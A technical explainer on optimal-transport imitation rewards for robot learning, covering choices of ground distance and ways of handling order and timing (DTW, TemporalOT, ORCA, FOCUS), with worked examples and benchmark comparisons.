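Suppose a state has two entries, the height of a block in metres and the speed of a joint in radians per second. In one attempt, the block is 0.1 m too low and the task fails. In another, the block is at the right height and the task succeeds, although the joint turns 0.5 radians per second too fast. The Euclidean distance from the expert's state is 0.1 for the failure and 0.5 for the success. If height is measured in centimetres instead, the failure's distance becomes 10, while the success's stays at 0.5.

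Zhu and colleagues therefore advise normalising coordinates with different units so that none dominates. A common method is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation in the demonstrations, which gives the most weight to the coordinates that the expert varied least. This is sensible for the tilt of a full cup, which the expert held steady on purpose, but not for a joint that the expert never used, where a harmless offset of one degree could outweigh everything else.

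Scaling doesn't help when the important entry is one of many. The simulated ant, a standard four-legged test body, has 111 entries in its state. Suppose that after scaling, ordinary variation puts every entry 0.5 away from the expert's value. The Euclidean distance is then 5.3. If the one entry that decides the task is off by 3 instead, the distance rises only to 6.0. Other differences between two trajectories can easily mask this 15% increase.

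### Cosine distance and the shape of the cost

Cosine distance, which OTR uses on its locomotion tasks, depends only on the angle between two state vectors:

c(x, y) = 1 − x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine distance compares only the directions of two vectors, so the cost between (1, 1) and (2, 2) is zero. If the entries are forward speed and steps per second, a robot that walks and one that goes twice as fast with twice as many steps per second count as identical. Cosine distance is therefore not a true distance. Two states with zero cost between them can have very different task rewards, so the guarantee that a small transport cost keeps the task reward close to the expert's doesn't apply.

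The cosine cost also depends on where each coordinate has its zero. Subtracting 1 from the first entry of (1, 1) and (2, 2) gives (0, 1) and (1, 2), which raises the cost from 0 to 0.11 although the physical situation is the same.

Cosine distance always lies between 0 and 2, so settings such as the smoothing strength ε carry over more easily from one task to another.

Chang and colleagues compared several cost functions within one method, using ten demonstrations and five random seeds. Their default is the square root of the Euclidean distance. The table gives the change in score when they replaced this default.

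| Cost | Hopper | Walker | Cheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | −5% | −1% | −2% | −2% | −23% |
| Cosine | 0% | −10% | −4% | −3% | −35% |
| Squared Euclidean | −37% | −22% | −12% | −16% | −48% |

In this table, OTR's results with cosine and Euclidean distance differ by at most 12 points, although *Align Your Intents* warns that they "can vary drastically" with that choice. Squaring the distance worsens the results far more.

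Chang and colleagues explain that the square root plays down large differences in magnitude, which helps most on the humanoid because it has many coordinates. The function applied to the distance also changes which states are penalized. Suppose the learner visits 0 and 1 on a line and the expert visits 1 and 2. One transport plan moves both learner states by 1, and another leaves the learner's 1 in place and moves the 0 to 2. The two plans tie under Euclidean distance. Under the square root, the second plan has the lower total (1.41 against 2, before dividing by the number of states), so the learner's visit to 1 gets the highest possible reward and the visit to 0 gets the whole penalty. The first plan has the lower total under the squared distance (2 against 4), and the penalty is split equally between both states, including the one that the expert also visited.

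### States on either side of a wall

Rescaling can't fix a distance that doesn't account for how the agent can move. One example is a maze with two parallel corridors, one unit apart, separated by a wall that stops just short of the right-hand end. The expert starts at the left end of the upper corridor, moves through positions 0 to 5, steps down around the end of the wall and returns through positions 5 to 0 in the lower corridor, visiting 12 states in total. The straight-line distance from start to goal is 1, but the route takes 11 steps.

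The table gives the optimal transport costs of three learners under two ground costs. The first learner copies the expert, the second walks to the end of the upper corridor and back without going around the wall, and the third stays at the start.

| Learner | Straight-line distance | Steps along the route |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the expert | 0 | 0 |
| Walks up and down the upper corridor | 0.50 | 3.0 |
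| Stays at the start | 2.67 | 5.5 |

With straight-line distance, the learner that never leaves the upper corridor has a transport cost 81% lower than that of standing still. With distance counted in steps, its cost is 45% lower, which is much closer to the half of the route it has covered. Both distances rank the three learners correctly, because transport requires the learner to cover the whole demonstration. But with straight-line distance, solving the hard part of the task reduces the cost only a little further.

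If a map is available, the length of the shortest route is the obvious ground cost. Most robots don't have a map that covers their full state, which includes joint angles and objects as well as a position on the floor.

### Matching transitions instead of states

Chang and colleagues' method, Observational Off-Policy Sinkhorn (OOPS), changes the transport plan to match transitions (s, s′), each made of a state and the one that follows it. It represents a trajectory as a list of these transitions and measures the distance between whole transitions. The rest of the procedure stays the same, and the method needs no expert actions.

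Suppose the expert visits 0, 1, 2 on a line and the learner visits 2, 1, 0. Matching states gives a transport distance of zero. The expert's transitions are (0, 1) and (1, 2), while the learner's are (2, 1) and (1, 0). The optimal plan pairs (2, 1) with (1, 2) and (1, 0) with (0, 1), each at a Euclidean distance of 1.41, so matching transitions penalises the learner for going backwards.

The penalty for going backwards shrinks as the time step gets shorter, because a forward transition from x to x + h and the backward transition from x + h to x are 1.41h apart. If the agent covers the same two units in 1,000 steps, the penalty drops to about 0.003. Including velocities in the state avoids this, as does pairing states several steps apart.

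Chang and colleagues tested OOPS on five simulated bodies with one demonstration and up to one million environment steps. The table gives each method's score as a fraction of the expert's, averaged over five seeds. OPOLO is an adversarial method that also estimates the expert's missing actions.

| Method | Hopper | Walker | Cheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOPS | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
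| PWIL, states only | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| OPOLO | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| SIL, transitions | 0.17 | 0.07 | −0.17 | −0.41 | 0.07 |

The comparison puts SIL at a disadvantage because SIL needs far more practice than it was allowed here. The humanoid result is well short of the "near-expert performance in every evaluated task" claimed in the paper's introduction, and more demonstrations didn't help, with scores of 0.65 for four and 0.64 for ten. On three further robot tasks, OOPS scored between 0.93 and 1.01 with one demonstration.

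Matching transitions contributed little to this success, except on the walker. When Chang and colleagues went back to matching single states, the walker's score fell by 34%, but the other four bodies' scores changed by less than 1%. The bodies' states already include velocities, which show the direction of movement, so the next state adds little information. It is unclear why the walker is different. Transitions should matter more when the state contains only positions, as with a single camera image.

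### AILOT: a distance that counts steps

*Align Your Intents* replaces the raw state with a learned vector, so that the distance between two states reflects how many steps separate them. Its method, AILOT, labels recorded trajectories with rewards for offline learning, as OTR does.

The vector comes from an intention-conditioned value function (ICVF), a neural network V(s, s₊, z). Suppose an agent is in state s and is trying to reach z. V estimates how long it will take to arrive at s₊, counting −1 for every step before it gets there. The network has the form

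V(s, s₊, z) = φ(s)ᵀ T(z) ψ(s₊)

where φ and ψ turn states into vectors and T turns the intention into a matrix. Training uses only sequences of states, without actions or rewards. The loss gives extra weight to steps that make better progress towards z than the network expected, so V leans towards the length of a good route rather than an aimless one.

AILOT then keeps only ψ, which maps each state to 256 numbers called its intent. The network's estimate depends on s₊ only through ψ(s₊), so it must estimate that two states with the same intent take equally long to reach from any starting state. Two positions on either side of a wall take different times to reach from some starting states, so training pushes their intents apart.

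On the benchmark data, the squared distance between two intents from the same trajectory grows almost in proportion to the number of steps between them, while the squared distance between raw states rises and falls. Squaring therefore makes sense for intents, although it did so badly in Chang and colleagues' comparison. If the squared distance is proportional to the number of steps, the squared distances over two successive stretches of a route add up to the squared distance over the whole route.

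The ground cost compares two moments from each trajectory:

Cᵢⱼ = ‖ψ(sᵢ) − ψ(eⱼ)‖² + ‖ψ(sᵢ₊ₖ) − ψ(eⱼ₊ₖ)‖²

The second term compares the states k steps later, and k = 2 worked best. Like the transitions in OOPS, this term ensures that a learner state gets a low cost only if the learner is also heading where the expert was heading. AILOT also drops the part of the demonstration before the expert state closest to the learner's starting state. The remaining steps, including the exponential squashing, follow OTR.

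With one demonstration, AILOT averaged 81.4 on the nine locomotion datasets from the main OTR test, compared with OTR's 76.2. Three of the nine datasets account for three quarters of the gain over OTR. The other results are:

- **Mazes.** On six datasets in which the simulated ant walks through a maze, AILOT totalled 428 and OTR 396. The biggest gain came on one of the two datasets from the largest maze, where the score rose from 48 to 67. AILOT did slightly worse than OTR on two of the smaller-maze datasets.
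- **Simulated hand.** The total rose from 122 to 162, again almost entirely because of the two pen-turning datasets.
- **Unusual behaviour.** A hopper learned to copy a demonstrated backflip from a dataset of purely random movements.

When the researchers added the look-ahead term to OTR, its scores rose by at most 0.6 on the six datasets they report. The look-ahead therefore doesn't explain the difference, which they attribute to the intents.

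The intents are a plausible explanation for AILOT's lead over OTR, but the exponential squashing matters about as much. On the six cheetah and walker datasets, AILOT averaged 74.8 with its usual squashing constants and 69.7 with both set to 1. OTR averaged 71.5 on the same datasets with its own usual constants. Anyone who compares two ground costs should therefore tune the squashing for each.

AILOT also needs many unlabelled trajectories of acceptable quality. The researchers expect it to do worse when the expert pursues several goals, because the expert's intentions are then harder to identify.

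### LWAIL: a learned space for a critic

Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning (LWAIL), from Yang and colleagues, applies the same kind of value function to methods that use a critic instead of a transport plan. The ground cost is harder to change in these methods because they usually keep the critic 1-Lipschitz by penalising steep gradients, which measure slope per unit of Euclidean distance. LWAIL keeps the Euclidean distance but changes the space by giving the critic φ(s) and φ(s′), the learned vectors for a state and its successor.

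LWAIL works in two stages:

1. Collect 10,000 transitions from random movements, train the value function on them and freeze φ. This is 1% of the data that the agent later gathers for itself.
2. Train the critic and the policy in alternation, as WAIL does, with the critic's output squashed to lie between 0 and 1.

Yang and colleagues argue that the ground metric matters in practice for two reasons. First, neural networks have difficulty assigning different values to states that are numerically almost the same. Second, the Wasserstein distance is built from the ground metric, so a poor metric yields a "discontinuous, highly non-smooth loss landscape". They concede that the metric wouldn't matter with unlimited data and perfect training, because an exact match with the expert's transitions has zero cost under any distance.

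The maze illustrates the first reason. If two states lie 0.1 apart on either side of a thin wall, a 1-Lipschitz critic can give them rewards that differ by at most 0.1, even if one is next to the goal and the goal can be reached from the other only by a long path. Yang and colleagues don't measure the smoothness of the objective directly, so the evidence for the second reason comes from the overall results.

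They also offer a theorem meant to show that the share of time a goal-seeking agent spends on each transition is approximately a linear function of φ(s). But the coefficients in the proof change from one transition to the next, and with that much freedom almost any embedding would satisfy the theorem, so the experiments are better evidence.

The following scores are for agents trained on one demonstration, with and without the learned space. In the first four rows, a score of 100 is roughly expert level, and the maze scores can go well above 100.

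| Task | With the learned space | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 109 | 108 |
| Cheetah | 90 | 86 |
| Walker | 107 | 62 |
| Ant | 91 | 41 |
| Large maze, usual start | 157 | 148 |
| Large maze, shifted start | 157 | −11 |
| Ant in a small maze | 35 | 0 |

In the large maze, the version without the learned space performs almost as well when the agent starts in its normal state, but fails completely when random noise shifts that state. This fits the concession about perfect training, because an agent that can follow the expert's exact path doesn't need a good distance unless it has to find its way back to that path.

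LWAIL averaged 99 over the four bodies, ahead of all 14 other methods in the comparison, the best of which scored 93. On the ant, however, it scored 91, well below the expert's 117 and behind several of the other methods. The comparison leaves out OOPS, which matched its own expert on the ant with a fixed distance and one demonstration. The two papers used different experts, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but a learned space is clearly not necessary for running tasks.

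Adding the learned vectors can also hurt a method's performance. When Yang and colleagues gave them to an earlier Wasserstein critic method, its average score fell from 90 to 53, and its score on the ant task fell from 88 to 3. Two other ways of learning vectors worked fairly well in LWAIL, both averaging 87. One of them trains the network to give similar vectors to consecutive states.

Data from random movements was enough to learn a good space for these bodies, and using a million transitions or expert data instead brought no improvement. This may not hold for a robot arm, because random movements almost never lift a block. The value function would be trained on hardly any states with the block in the air, so it could learn little about the distances between them.

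AILOT and LWAIL are also limited because the distance between two vectors is the same in both directions, while the number of steps between two states often isn't. For example, dropping a block takes one step, but picking it up again takes many.

### Camera images and the small object that matters

Comparing camera images pixel by pixel works badly. In an 84 × 84 image, a block 5 pixels wide covers 25 of the 7,056 pixels, while a change in lighting affects all of them. Zhu and colleagues note that methods for visual tasks typically compute the cost in a learned feature space. An encoder, often a network already trained on a large collection of photographs, turns each image into a vector, and the ground cost is the cosine or Euclidean distance between vectors.

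Such encoders are less affected by lighting, but they can still lose small objects. One common design cuts an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 patches, computes a vector for each patch and averages them. A block that fits inside one patch contributes about half a percent of the average. Training may not correct this, because a network can usually learn to name the main subject of a photograph without recording the exact position of a small object in the corner. The distance between two videos of an arm rising, one with the block in the gripper and one without, can therefore be very small.

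*What Matters to You?* (2023) uses human judgements to train the encoder. People rank three videos at a time by how much they like the behaviour, and the ranking determines which videos should count as similar. Suppose the robot puts the block in the bin in video A, sets it down just beside the bin in video B, and puts it in the bin but knocks over a mug in video C. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, the encoder is trained to place A closer to B than to C. An ordinary encoder might place A closer to C, because the arm moves in almost the same way in both videos.

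The transport cost between two videos' image vectors measures how similar the videos are, and training adjusts the encoder until these costs agree with the human answers. People only have to say which outcome they prefer, without specifying which feature matters. The same transport cost can then score the robot's attempts against a preferred video.

The researchers also tried training a single network to predict the reward directly from the same rankings, but found that this took a "prohibitive amount of human feedback". When the rankings are used only to train the encoder, the network has less to learn because the transport calculation and the preferred video supply the rest of the reward. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) applies this encoder-only approach to visuomotor policies, which turn camera images directly into robot actions.

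The resulting distance reflects the preferences of the people who ranked the videos. If none of the videos shows a mug falling over, the encoder can't learn from their rankings that mugs matter.

### Which distance to use

When engineers know what the task depends on, they should probably choose the coordinates by hand. Zhu and colleagues recommend distances based on physics or on the goal when these are available. For lifting a block, the state could be the offsets from the gripper to the block and from the block to its target. With so few entries, irrelevant ones can't outweigh those that decide success. But someone has to work out what matters, which is part of the effort that demonstrations were supposed to save.

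For a body with a moderate number of joints and no obstacles, a scaled Euclidean distance or its square root is a good starting point. It needs no training, and the OOPS results show that it can be enough. Cosine distance suits encoder outputs better than raw states, if the vector's length carries no useful information. Matching transitions adds almost no computation and is worth doing when the state lacks velocities.

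A distance learned from movement makes the most sense when walls or other constraints separate states that look close, or when the agent will start from places the expert didn't. It requires data that covers the important parts of the task. Training the value function took Yang and colleagues 80 to 90 minutes on one graphics card, slightly longer than training the policy.

With images, using a ready-made encoder takes the least work and may be good enough if the objects that matter fill much of the picture. If they don't, cropping the image around them or tracking their positions is simpler than collecting human rankings. Rankings are most useful when the important difference is hard to write down, such as how carefully the robot moves around other people's belongings.

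## Handling differences in order and speed

Plain optimal transport ignores the order in which states occur. It gives every recorded state the same mass, so the reward still depends on how long the expert spent in each place. Either property can make a failed attempt score as high as a successful one.

### The same score backwards

When the expert visits 0, 1, 2, a learner that visits 0, 1, 1.5 has a transport cost of ⅙. A learner that visits the same states in reverse order, 1.5, 1, 0, has the same cost, although it starts near the goal and walks away from it.

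Zhu and colleagues call a trajectory treated this way a "bag of states". *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the same failure in a small grid world. The demonstration goes clockwise round the grid, but a learner that goes anticlockwise, reaching the subgoals in reverse order, gets the same reward as one that follows the demonstration.

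The problem also occurs on real robots. In *See to Touch*, Guzey, Dai and colleagues (2023) trained a four-fingered robot hand on six tasks, such as opening a mint box and unstacking bowls, using a transport reward computed from camera images and one demonstration per task. When they matched all the frames, a failed attempt and a successful one both got a reward of −11. The hand's pose was similar in both, and the transport plan could pair frames from the start of the attempt with frames from the end of the demonstration. Policies trained this way succeeded in 18 of 60 trials.

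Guzey and colleagues then matched only the last ten frames of the attempt with the last frame of the demonstration, and success rose to 44 of 60. This reward carries no information about order either. It probably worked because the robot began by replaying the expert's recorded actions and learned only corrections to them, so the steps were already in the right order. A robot that started from scratch would have had to find that order itself.

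### When ignoring order helps

The same paper presents insensitivity to time as an advantage. A robot that repeats the first frame and stays one step behind would "only be lightly penalized", because transport can still match its frames well to neighbouring ones.

For steady movement in one direction, comparing each of the learner's states with the expert's state at the same time gives that same tolerance. A learner that runs one step late along a line has the same cost under both methods. The methods differ when a movement repeats. If the demonstration is 0, 1, 0, 1 and the learner does 1, 0, 1, 0, the step-by-step distance is 1 every time, while the transport cost is zero. Zero is the right cost for a runner that started on the other foot, which is one reason to expect plain transport to do well on the running bodies that dominate the benchmarks.

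Optimal transport ignores the order of states, but it can still penalize a learner for completing subtasks in a different order from the expert. This limits its benefit for tasks whose steps can come in any order. Suppose a robot has to put a red and a blue block in a box, and the expert starts with the red one. A learner that starts with the blue one passes through a state the expert never visited, with the blue block in the box and the red one on the table. That state lowers the learner's reward, although the result is just as good.

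### Equal weights also set the pace

Suppose the expert hesitates before moving, so the demonstration is 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. One learner goes straight to the goal and stays there, visiting 0, 1, 2, 2, 2. Another never moves. Each of the five entries in a trajectory has a mass of ⅕.

The quick learner visits position 0 only once, but the demonstration visits it three times. Two of the learner's other states therefore have to supply mass to position 0, and the minimum transport cost is (0 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 0)/5 = 0.8. The learner that never moves matches the whole pause exactly and differs from the demonstration only in the last two states, so its transport cost is (0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 2)/5 = 0.6 and it gets the better score.

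The simplest remedy is to edit the demonstration. Guzey and colleagues removed stretches of their recordings in which the movement added up to less than 1 cm. Trimming the pause here leaves 0, 1, 2, with a mass of ⅓ each. The quick learner's cost falls to 0.4 and the idle learner's rises to 1. The quick learner's remaining cost comes from staying at the goal longer than the expert did. Ending the attempt at success avoids this, if there is a way to detect success.

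Trimming is wrong when the pause is part of the task, as when a robot holds a cup under a tap until it is full. Demonstrated durations can also be useful. *StructRL* (2026), which is not a transport method, divides long robot tasks into subtasks and sets the size of each subtask's reward according to how long it took in the demonstrations. Replacing these durations with equal shares of the available time reduced success from 49.2% to 43.1%.

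### Dynamic time warping: in order, at any speed

Dynamic time warping (DTW) is an older way of aligning two sequences that run at different speeds. It keeps the table of pairwise costs but replaces the transport plan with a path through it. *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025) gives the three rules for the path:

- it starts by pairing the two first states and ends by pairing the two last ones;
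- it never goes backwards in either sequence;
- it never skips a state, so each move advances one sequence, or both, by a single step.

Write D(i, j) for the cost of the cheapest path that has reached learner state i and expert state j. Then

D(i, j) = c(sᵢ, eⱼ) + min{ D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1) }

The computer fills in this table from the first corner to the last, then traces the lowest-cost path back. Each learner state's reward is minus the total cost of its pairs on that path. A common variant allows only pairs with |i − j| ≤ w, which saves time and rules out extreme distortions of timing.

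DTW solves the pause example because one learner state can pair with any number of expert states. The quick learner's single visit to 0 covers the whole pause, and its three visits to 2 all pair with the expert's last state, for a total of 0. The learner that never moves pays 1 + 2 = 3, because the path has to pass through every expert state. (These totals are sums, without the division by 5.)

The freedom to stretch creates a different loophole. A learner can reach an intermediate state, stay there without penalty until the end, and then take a single penalty for everything it skipped. Suppose a fast demonstration jumps from 0 to 1 to 6, while the learner can move only one unit per step. A learner that completes the route visits 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. The states between 1 and 6 aren't in the demonstration, so its total penalty is 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6. A learner that stops at 1 is penalized only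 for pairing its last state with the expert's 6, a penalty of 5, so it scores better than the learner that finishes.

Discounting makes stopping more attractive, because the whole penalty is applied at the last step. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Huey and colleagues used for their robot-arm tasks, a penalty 50 steps away counts for about half a percent of an immediate one. Their second counterexample is a grid world in which a learner stuck at the second subgoal earns the same DTW reward as one that completes every subgoal.

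### TemporalOT: keep the plan near the diagonal

TemporalOT, from Fu, Zhang and colleagues' *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*, keeps the transport plan and makes two changes. The first is to compare short stretches of video instead of single frames:

ĉ(sᵢ, eⱼ) = (1/k) Σₕ c(sᵢ₊ₕ, eⱼ₊ₕ), for h = 0, …, k − 1

With k = 3, the cost of a pair is the average distance over that moment and the next two steps. This extends the transition matching in OOPS and makes the costs less noisy, since one misleading image gets only a third of the weight.

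The second change is a mask. It allows mass to move only between states whose positions in the two sequences differ by at most m:

Mᵢⱼ = 1 if |i − j| ≤ m, and 0 otherwise

Sinkhorn's algorithm needs almost no modification. Setting Kᵢⱼ = Mᵢⱼ exp(−ĉᵢⱼ/ε) gives forbidden pairs a value of zero, and the row and column updates stay the same. (The objective as printed applies the row and column totals to the whole plan, which would let mass outside the window travel free. The derivation in the appendix applies them to the masked plan, as it should.)

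With m = 1, the mask raises the cost of the backwards learner (1.5, 1, 0) from ⅙ to 1.17, because its first state can no longer pair with the expert's last. The cost of 0, 1, 1.5 stays at ⅙.

Fu and colleagues tested TemporalOT on nine tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. They computed the reward from two video demonstrations per task, using a ready-made image encoder. The goal moved between attempts, and an attempt counted as successful only if the task was solved at the attempt's last step. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five seeds. Plain transport and TemporalOT both used a discount factor of 0.9. The third column shows results from training on the true reward, which is 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

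| Task | Plain transport | TemporalOT | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 76.6 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| Button-press | 85.2 | 92.4 | 14.0 |
| Door-lock | 2.8 | 33.4 | 86.2 |
| Door-open | 30.2 | 78.4 | 0.0 |
| Hand-insert | 11.2 | 36.8 | 0.8 |
| Lever-pull | 35.6 | 53.6 | 0.0 |
| Push | 7.0 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Stick-push | 48.8 | 97.6 | 0.0 |
| Window-open | 22.4 | 55.2 | 85.6 |
| Average | 35.5 | 61.1 | 20.8 |

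TemporalOT did better than plain transport on every task, which is more convincing than a higher average due to one or two tasks. But part of the gap depends on the discount factor. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 improved plain transport's results on six tasks and worsened them on three. Choosing the better setting for each task would raise plain transport's average to 44. A method that adjusts the discount factor during training averaged 35.9.

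On door-lock and window-open, where the arm could succeed by accident, training on the true reward worked far better than any imitation reward. In many of TemporalOT's failures, the arm copied the expert's motion but didn't grasp the object. The likely cause is the encoder, which no change to the timing would fix.

Removing either the mask or the longer comparison made the results worse. The mask mattered more for opening the door, and the longer comparison mattered more for pushing with the stick. Medium windows worked best for both the mask and the comparison. If k is too large, the cost at each step depends too much on what happens later. If m is too small, the learner gets information from only a few expert frames, and if m is too large, the method becomes plain transport again. Fu and colleagues settled on k = 3 and m = 10. They also tried centring the window on the lowest-cost expert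 state up to the current step instead of on the diagonal, which worked slightly better.

### What the mask can't fix

TemporalOT's mask relies on the learner moving at about the expert's speed. In the pause example, pairing the states strictly in order already gives the optimal plan for both learners, so the mask, like any other that keeps the diagonal, leaves the transport cost at 0.8 for finishing quickly and 0.6 for never moving.

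The longer comparison can help because it extends past the end of a short pause. With k = 3, and the last state repeated where the comparison runs past the end of a trajectory, the quick learner's cost is 0.73 and the idle learner's is 1.0, so the ranking is right. But if the expert waits for nine steps instead of three, the quick learner's cost is 1.42 and the idle learner's is 0.45, so the ranking is wrong.

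Huey and colleagues' third counterexample shows the same weakness with a demonstration that is too fast. One learner makes steady progress and completes the task. Another spends two steps at each of the early subgoals and runs out of time, yet gets the higher TemporalOT reward. Equal weights give every demonstration frame an equal share of the learner's time, however long it takes to get from one frame to the next.

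Fu and colleagues tested the effect of speed by keeping only every second, third or fourth frame of the demonstration. Success on the basketball task fell from 94.4% at normal speed to 91.8%, 77.2% and 43.8%, respectively. They suggest that the faster versions probably lost important frames. Dropping frames changes both speed and content, so the test can't separate their effects. It does show that uniformly doubling a demonstration's speed can do little harm.

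### ORCA: have the earlier steps happened yet?

ORCA (ordered coverage alignment), the method that Huey and colleagues propose, gives up on distributing mass. It treats every frame of the demonstration as a subgoal and scores whether the learner has reached them all in order. First it turns distances into closeness scores between 0 and 1:

pₜⱼ = exp(−λ c(sₜ, eⱼ))

Then it fills in a table Cₜⱼ, the extent to which the learner has covered expert states 1 to j, in order, by time t:

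Cₜⱼ = max{ Cₜ₋₁,ⱼ , Cₜ,ⱼ₋₁ · pₜⱼ }

The first option keeps the coverage that the learner had one step earlier. The second multiplies the coverage of the preceding subgoals by the learner's present closeness to subgoal j. Being at subgoal j is therefore worth little if the earlier ones are still missing. For the first subgoal, coverage is simply the best closeness so far. With N expert states, the reward at time t is

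rₜ = Cₜ,ₙ₋₁ · pₜ,ₙ, where n = N

so the learner has to have covered everything before the last subgoal and be at the last subgoal now. If the reward were simply Cₜ,ₙ, a learner could touch the goal once, leave and keep collecting.

Here is the quick learner from the pause example, with λ = 1:

| Step | Position | Coverage of the first four expert states | Closeness to the last | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
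| 1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At step 1, the learner is at 0 and covers all three frames of the pause. Its rewards add up to 3.42. The learner that never moves gets 0.05 at every step, or 0.25 in total. In the order example, the learner that visits 0, 1, 1.5 gets 1.02, and the one that visits them in reverse order gets 0.27.

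A learner that copies the paused demonstration exactly gets only 1.52, less than half of what the quick learner gets. ORCA gives reward for every step spent at the end of the completed sequence, so finishing early earns more than imitating the demonstration exactly. This is desirable if the expert hesitated for no reason. If the wait matters, the formula doesn't account for it unless something visible changes during it, such as the water level in the cup.

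The reward depends only on what the learner has done so far, so the agent can receive it immediately, unlike the rewards from a full transport plan. Because it still depends on the past, two visits to the same state can earn different amounts. For their robot-arm tasks, Huey and colleagues therefore gave the policy the fraction of the attempt that had elapsed as an input, which roughly indicates how much of the demonstration it should have covered.

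ORCA also drops a protection against detours that optimal transport provides. A transport plan must match every learner state to some part of the demonstration, so the states visited on a detour lower the reward. ORCA penalizes a detour only for the time it takes. If a learner knocks over a mug on the way and then reaches every frame of the demonstration, ORCA doesn't penalize it for the mug unless the fallen mug makes the later images look different.

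### Testing ORCA on mistimed demonstrations

Huey and colleagues tested the methods on ten Meta-World tasks with one video demonstration each. They kept the first fifth of each video at its original speed and sped up the rest by a factor of five to ten. The scores below are averaged over the tasks. Each score is the number of time steps at which the task is solved, divided by the same number for the expert, so a policy that succeeds early and stays successful can score above 1.

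| Reward | Average normalised return |
|---|---|
| DTW | 0.01 |
| Plain transport | 0.04 |
| TemporalOT | 0.11 |
| Threshold tracker | 0.16 |
| ORCA without pretraining | 0.49 |
| ORCA | 0.50 |

The threshold tracker is a hand-written rule that rewards closeness to the current subgoal and moves on to the next one when the learner is close enough. It beat all three matching methods, which suggests that keeping track of progress matters more here than finding the best alignment. ORCA's advantage over the tracker is about threefold, smaller than the 4.5-fold gain over TemporalOT that the paper emphasises.

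The comparison is reasonably fair to TemporalOT. The researchers stretched its mask to fit sequences of different lengths and also used the three-step comparison with the other matching rewards. But their score penalises slowness, and TemporalOT trains the arm to spend equal time on each frame. Fu and colleagues counted only whether the task was solved at the end. This difference in scoring, along with the uneven change of pace, may partly explain why a speed-up appears to do almost no harm in their basketball test but so much here.

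ORCA's scores varied widely between tasks, which its average doesn't show. It scored 1.25 on stick-push and between 0.62 and 0.89 on four others, including opening and closing a door, but 0.04 or less on hand-insert, push and basketball. On push, where the target object is small and the image distances are noisy, the threshold tracker did better, though it scored only 0.07.

A second test, on three of the tasks, varied how uneven the timing was and included demonstrations with pauses. TemporalOT got much worse with any misalignment, and ORCA outperformed it in every case. ORCA did worse with slow demonstrations than with fast ones. Its failed policies followed the general motion but missed details such as lining up the gripper with the object. The researchers suspect that the image distance is the cause, because it is more sensitive to the arm than to such details.

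They also trained a simulated humanoid to move its arms into four poses. Each demonstration consisted of ten images interpolated between the starting pose and the goal. The humanoid can't follow these images at that speed without losing its balance. The scores are the average number of steps, out of 120, that the humanoid spent standing in the right pose.

| Pose | TemporalOT | ORCA without pretraining | ORCA |
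|---|---|---|---|
| Left arm up | 5.3 | 65.9 | 81.6 |
| Right arm up | 7.7 | 92.5 | 49.6 |
| Arms out | 1.6 | 72.7 | 8.5 |
| Arms down | 11.6 | 19.7 | 33.4 |
| Average | 6.6 | 62.9 | 43.3 |

In this test, ready-made encoders gave rewards too noisy for training, so the researchers trained a network to estimate joint positions from images. They also added a reward for standing upright, separate from the one computed from the demonstration. With these additions, ORCA has a large advantage over TemporalOT on all four poses, though which version of ORCA does better varies by pose.

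### Why ORCA sometimes needs TemporalOT

The full version of ORCA uses TemporalOT's reward for the first half of training. With well-timed demonstrations, this raised the average Meta-World score from 0.33 to 0.57. With mistimed demonstrations, it made no difference on average, although it raised the stick-push score from 0.46 to 1.25 and lowered the door-open score from 1.60 to 0.89. It lowered the average score on the humanoid, where the policy learned almost nothing from TemporalOT's reward.

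The Stick-push task, in which the robot is supposed to pick up a stick and push a bottle with it, shows why ORCA can need pretraining. Without it, ORCA's policy moved the arm straight to the bottle without picking up the stick. The arm started close enough to the stick to get partial credit for the early frames, and then scored highly on the later ones.

The formula penalizes such shortcuts only slightly when image distances are small. If skipping the stick leaves the learner at a distance of 0.05 from each of ten frames, the product is multiplied by exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. A policy that reaches the end early enough can make up for that by spending more steps there. TemporalOT's equal weighting corrects this tendency by training the arm to spend some time on every frame before ORCA starts rewarding speed.

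ORCA without pretraining did better with mistimed demonstrations (0.49) than with well-timed ones (0.33). The mistimed demonstrations were sped up and kept only about a third of the frames, so ORCA's product had far fewer factors. Long videos may therefore be a problem for ORCA regardless of timing, and using fewer frames is an obvious thing to try.

Huey and colleagues also warn that the policy will fail if the demonstration contains subgoals that the learner can't reach. This is especially likely when the demonstrator has a different body from the learner's.

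### FOCUS: find the right place in a repeating motion

A runner has no final subgoal, and its stride may be half a cycle out of step with the demonstration. Cândido Ramos, Blondé and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, deal with this case by comparing short stretches. The learner acts for 32 steps, and the method draws eight random 32-step segments from the demonstrations. It solves a small transport problem between the learner's stretch and each segment, which gives eight costs ℓ₁, …, ℓ₈. Each segment then gets a weight

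wₖ = exp(−ℓₖ/β) / Σⱼ exp(−ℓⱼ/β)

and the learner's cost at each step is the weighted average of its costs under the eight plans. Segments that fit well count for more. With β = 0.5, the value used in the paper, two segments with costs of 0.1 and 1.1 would get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the costs were 0.1 and 0.2, the weights would be 0.55 and 0.45, which is hardly a choice at all, so β has to suit the scale of the costs.

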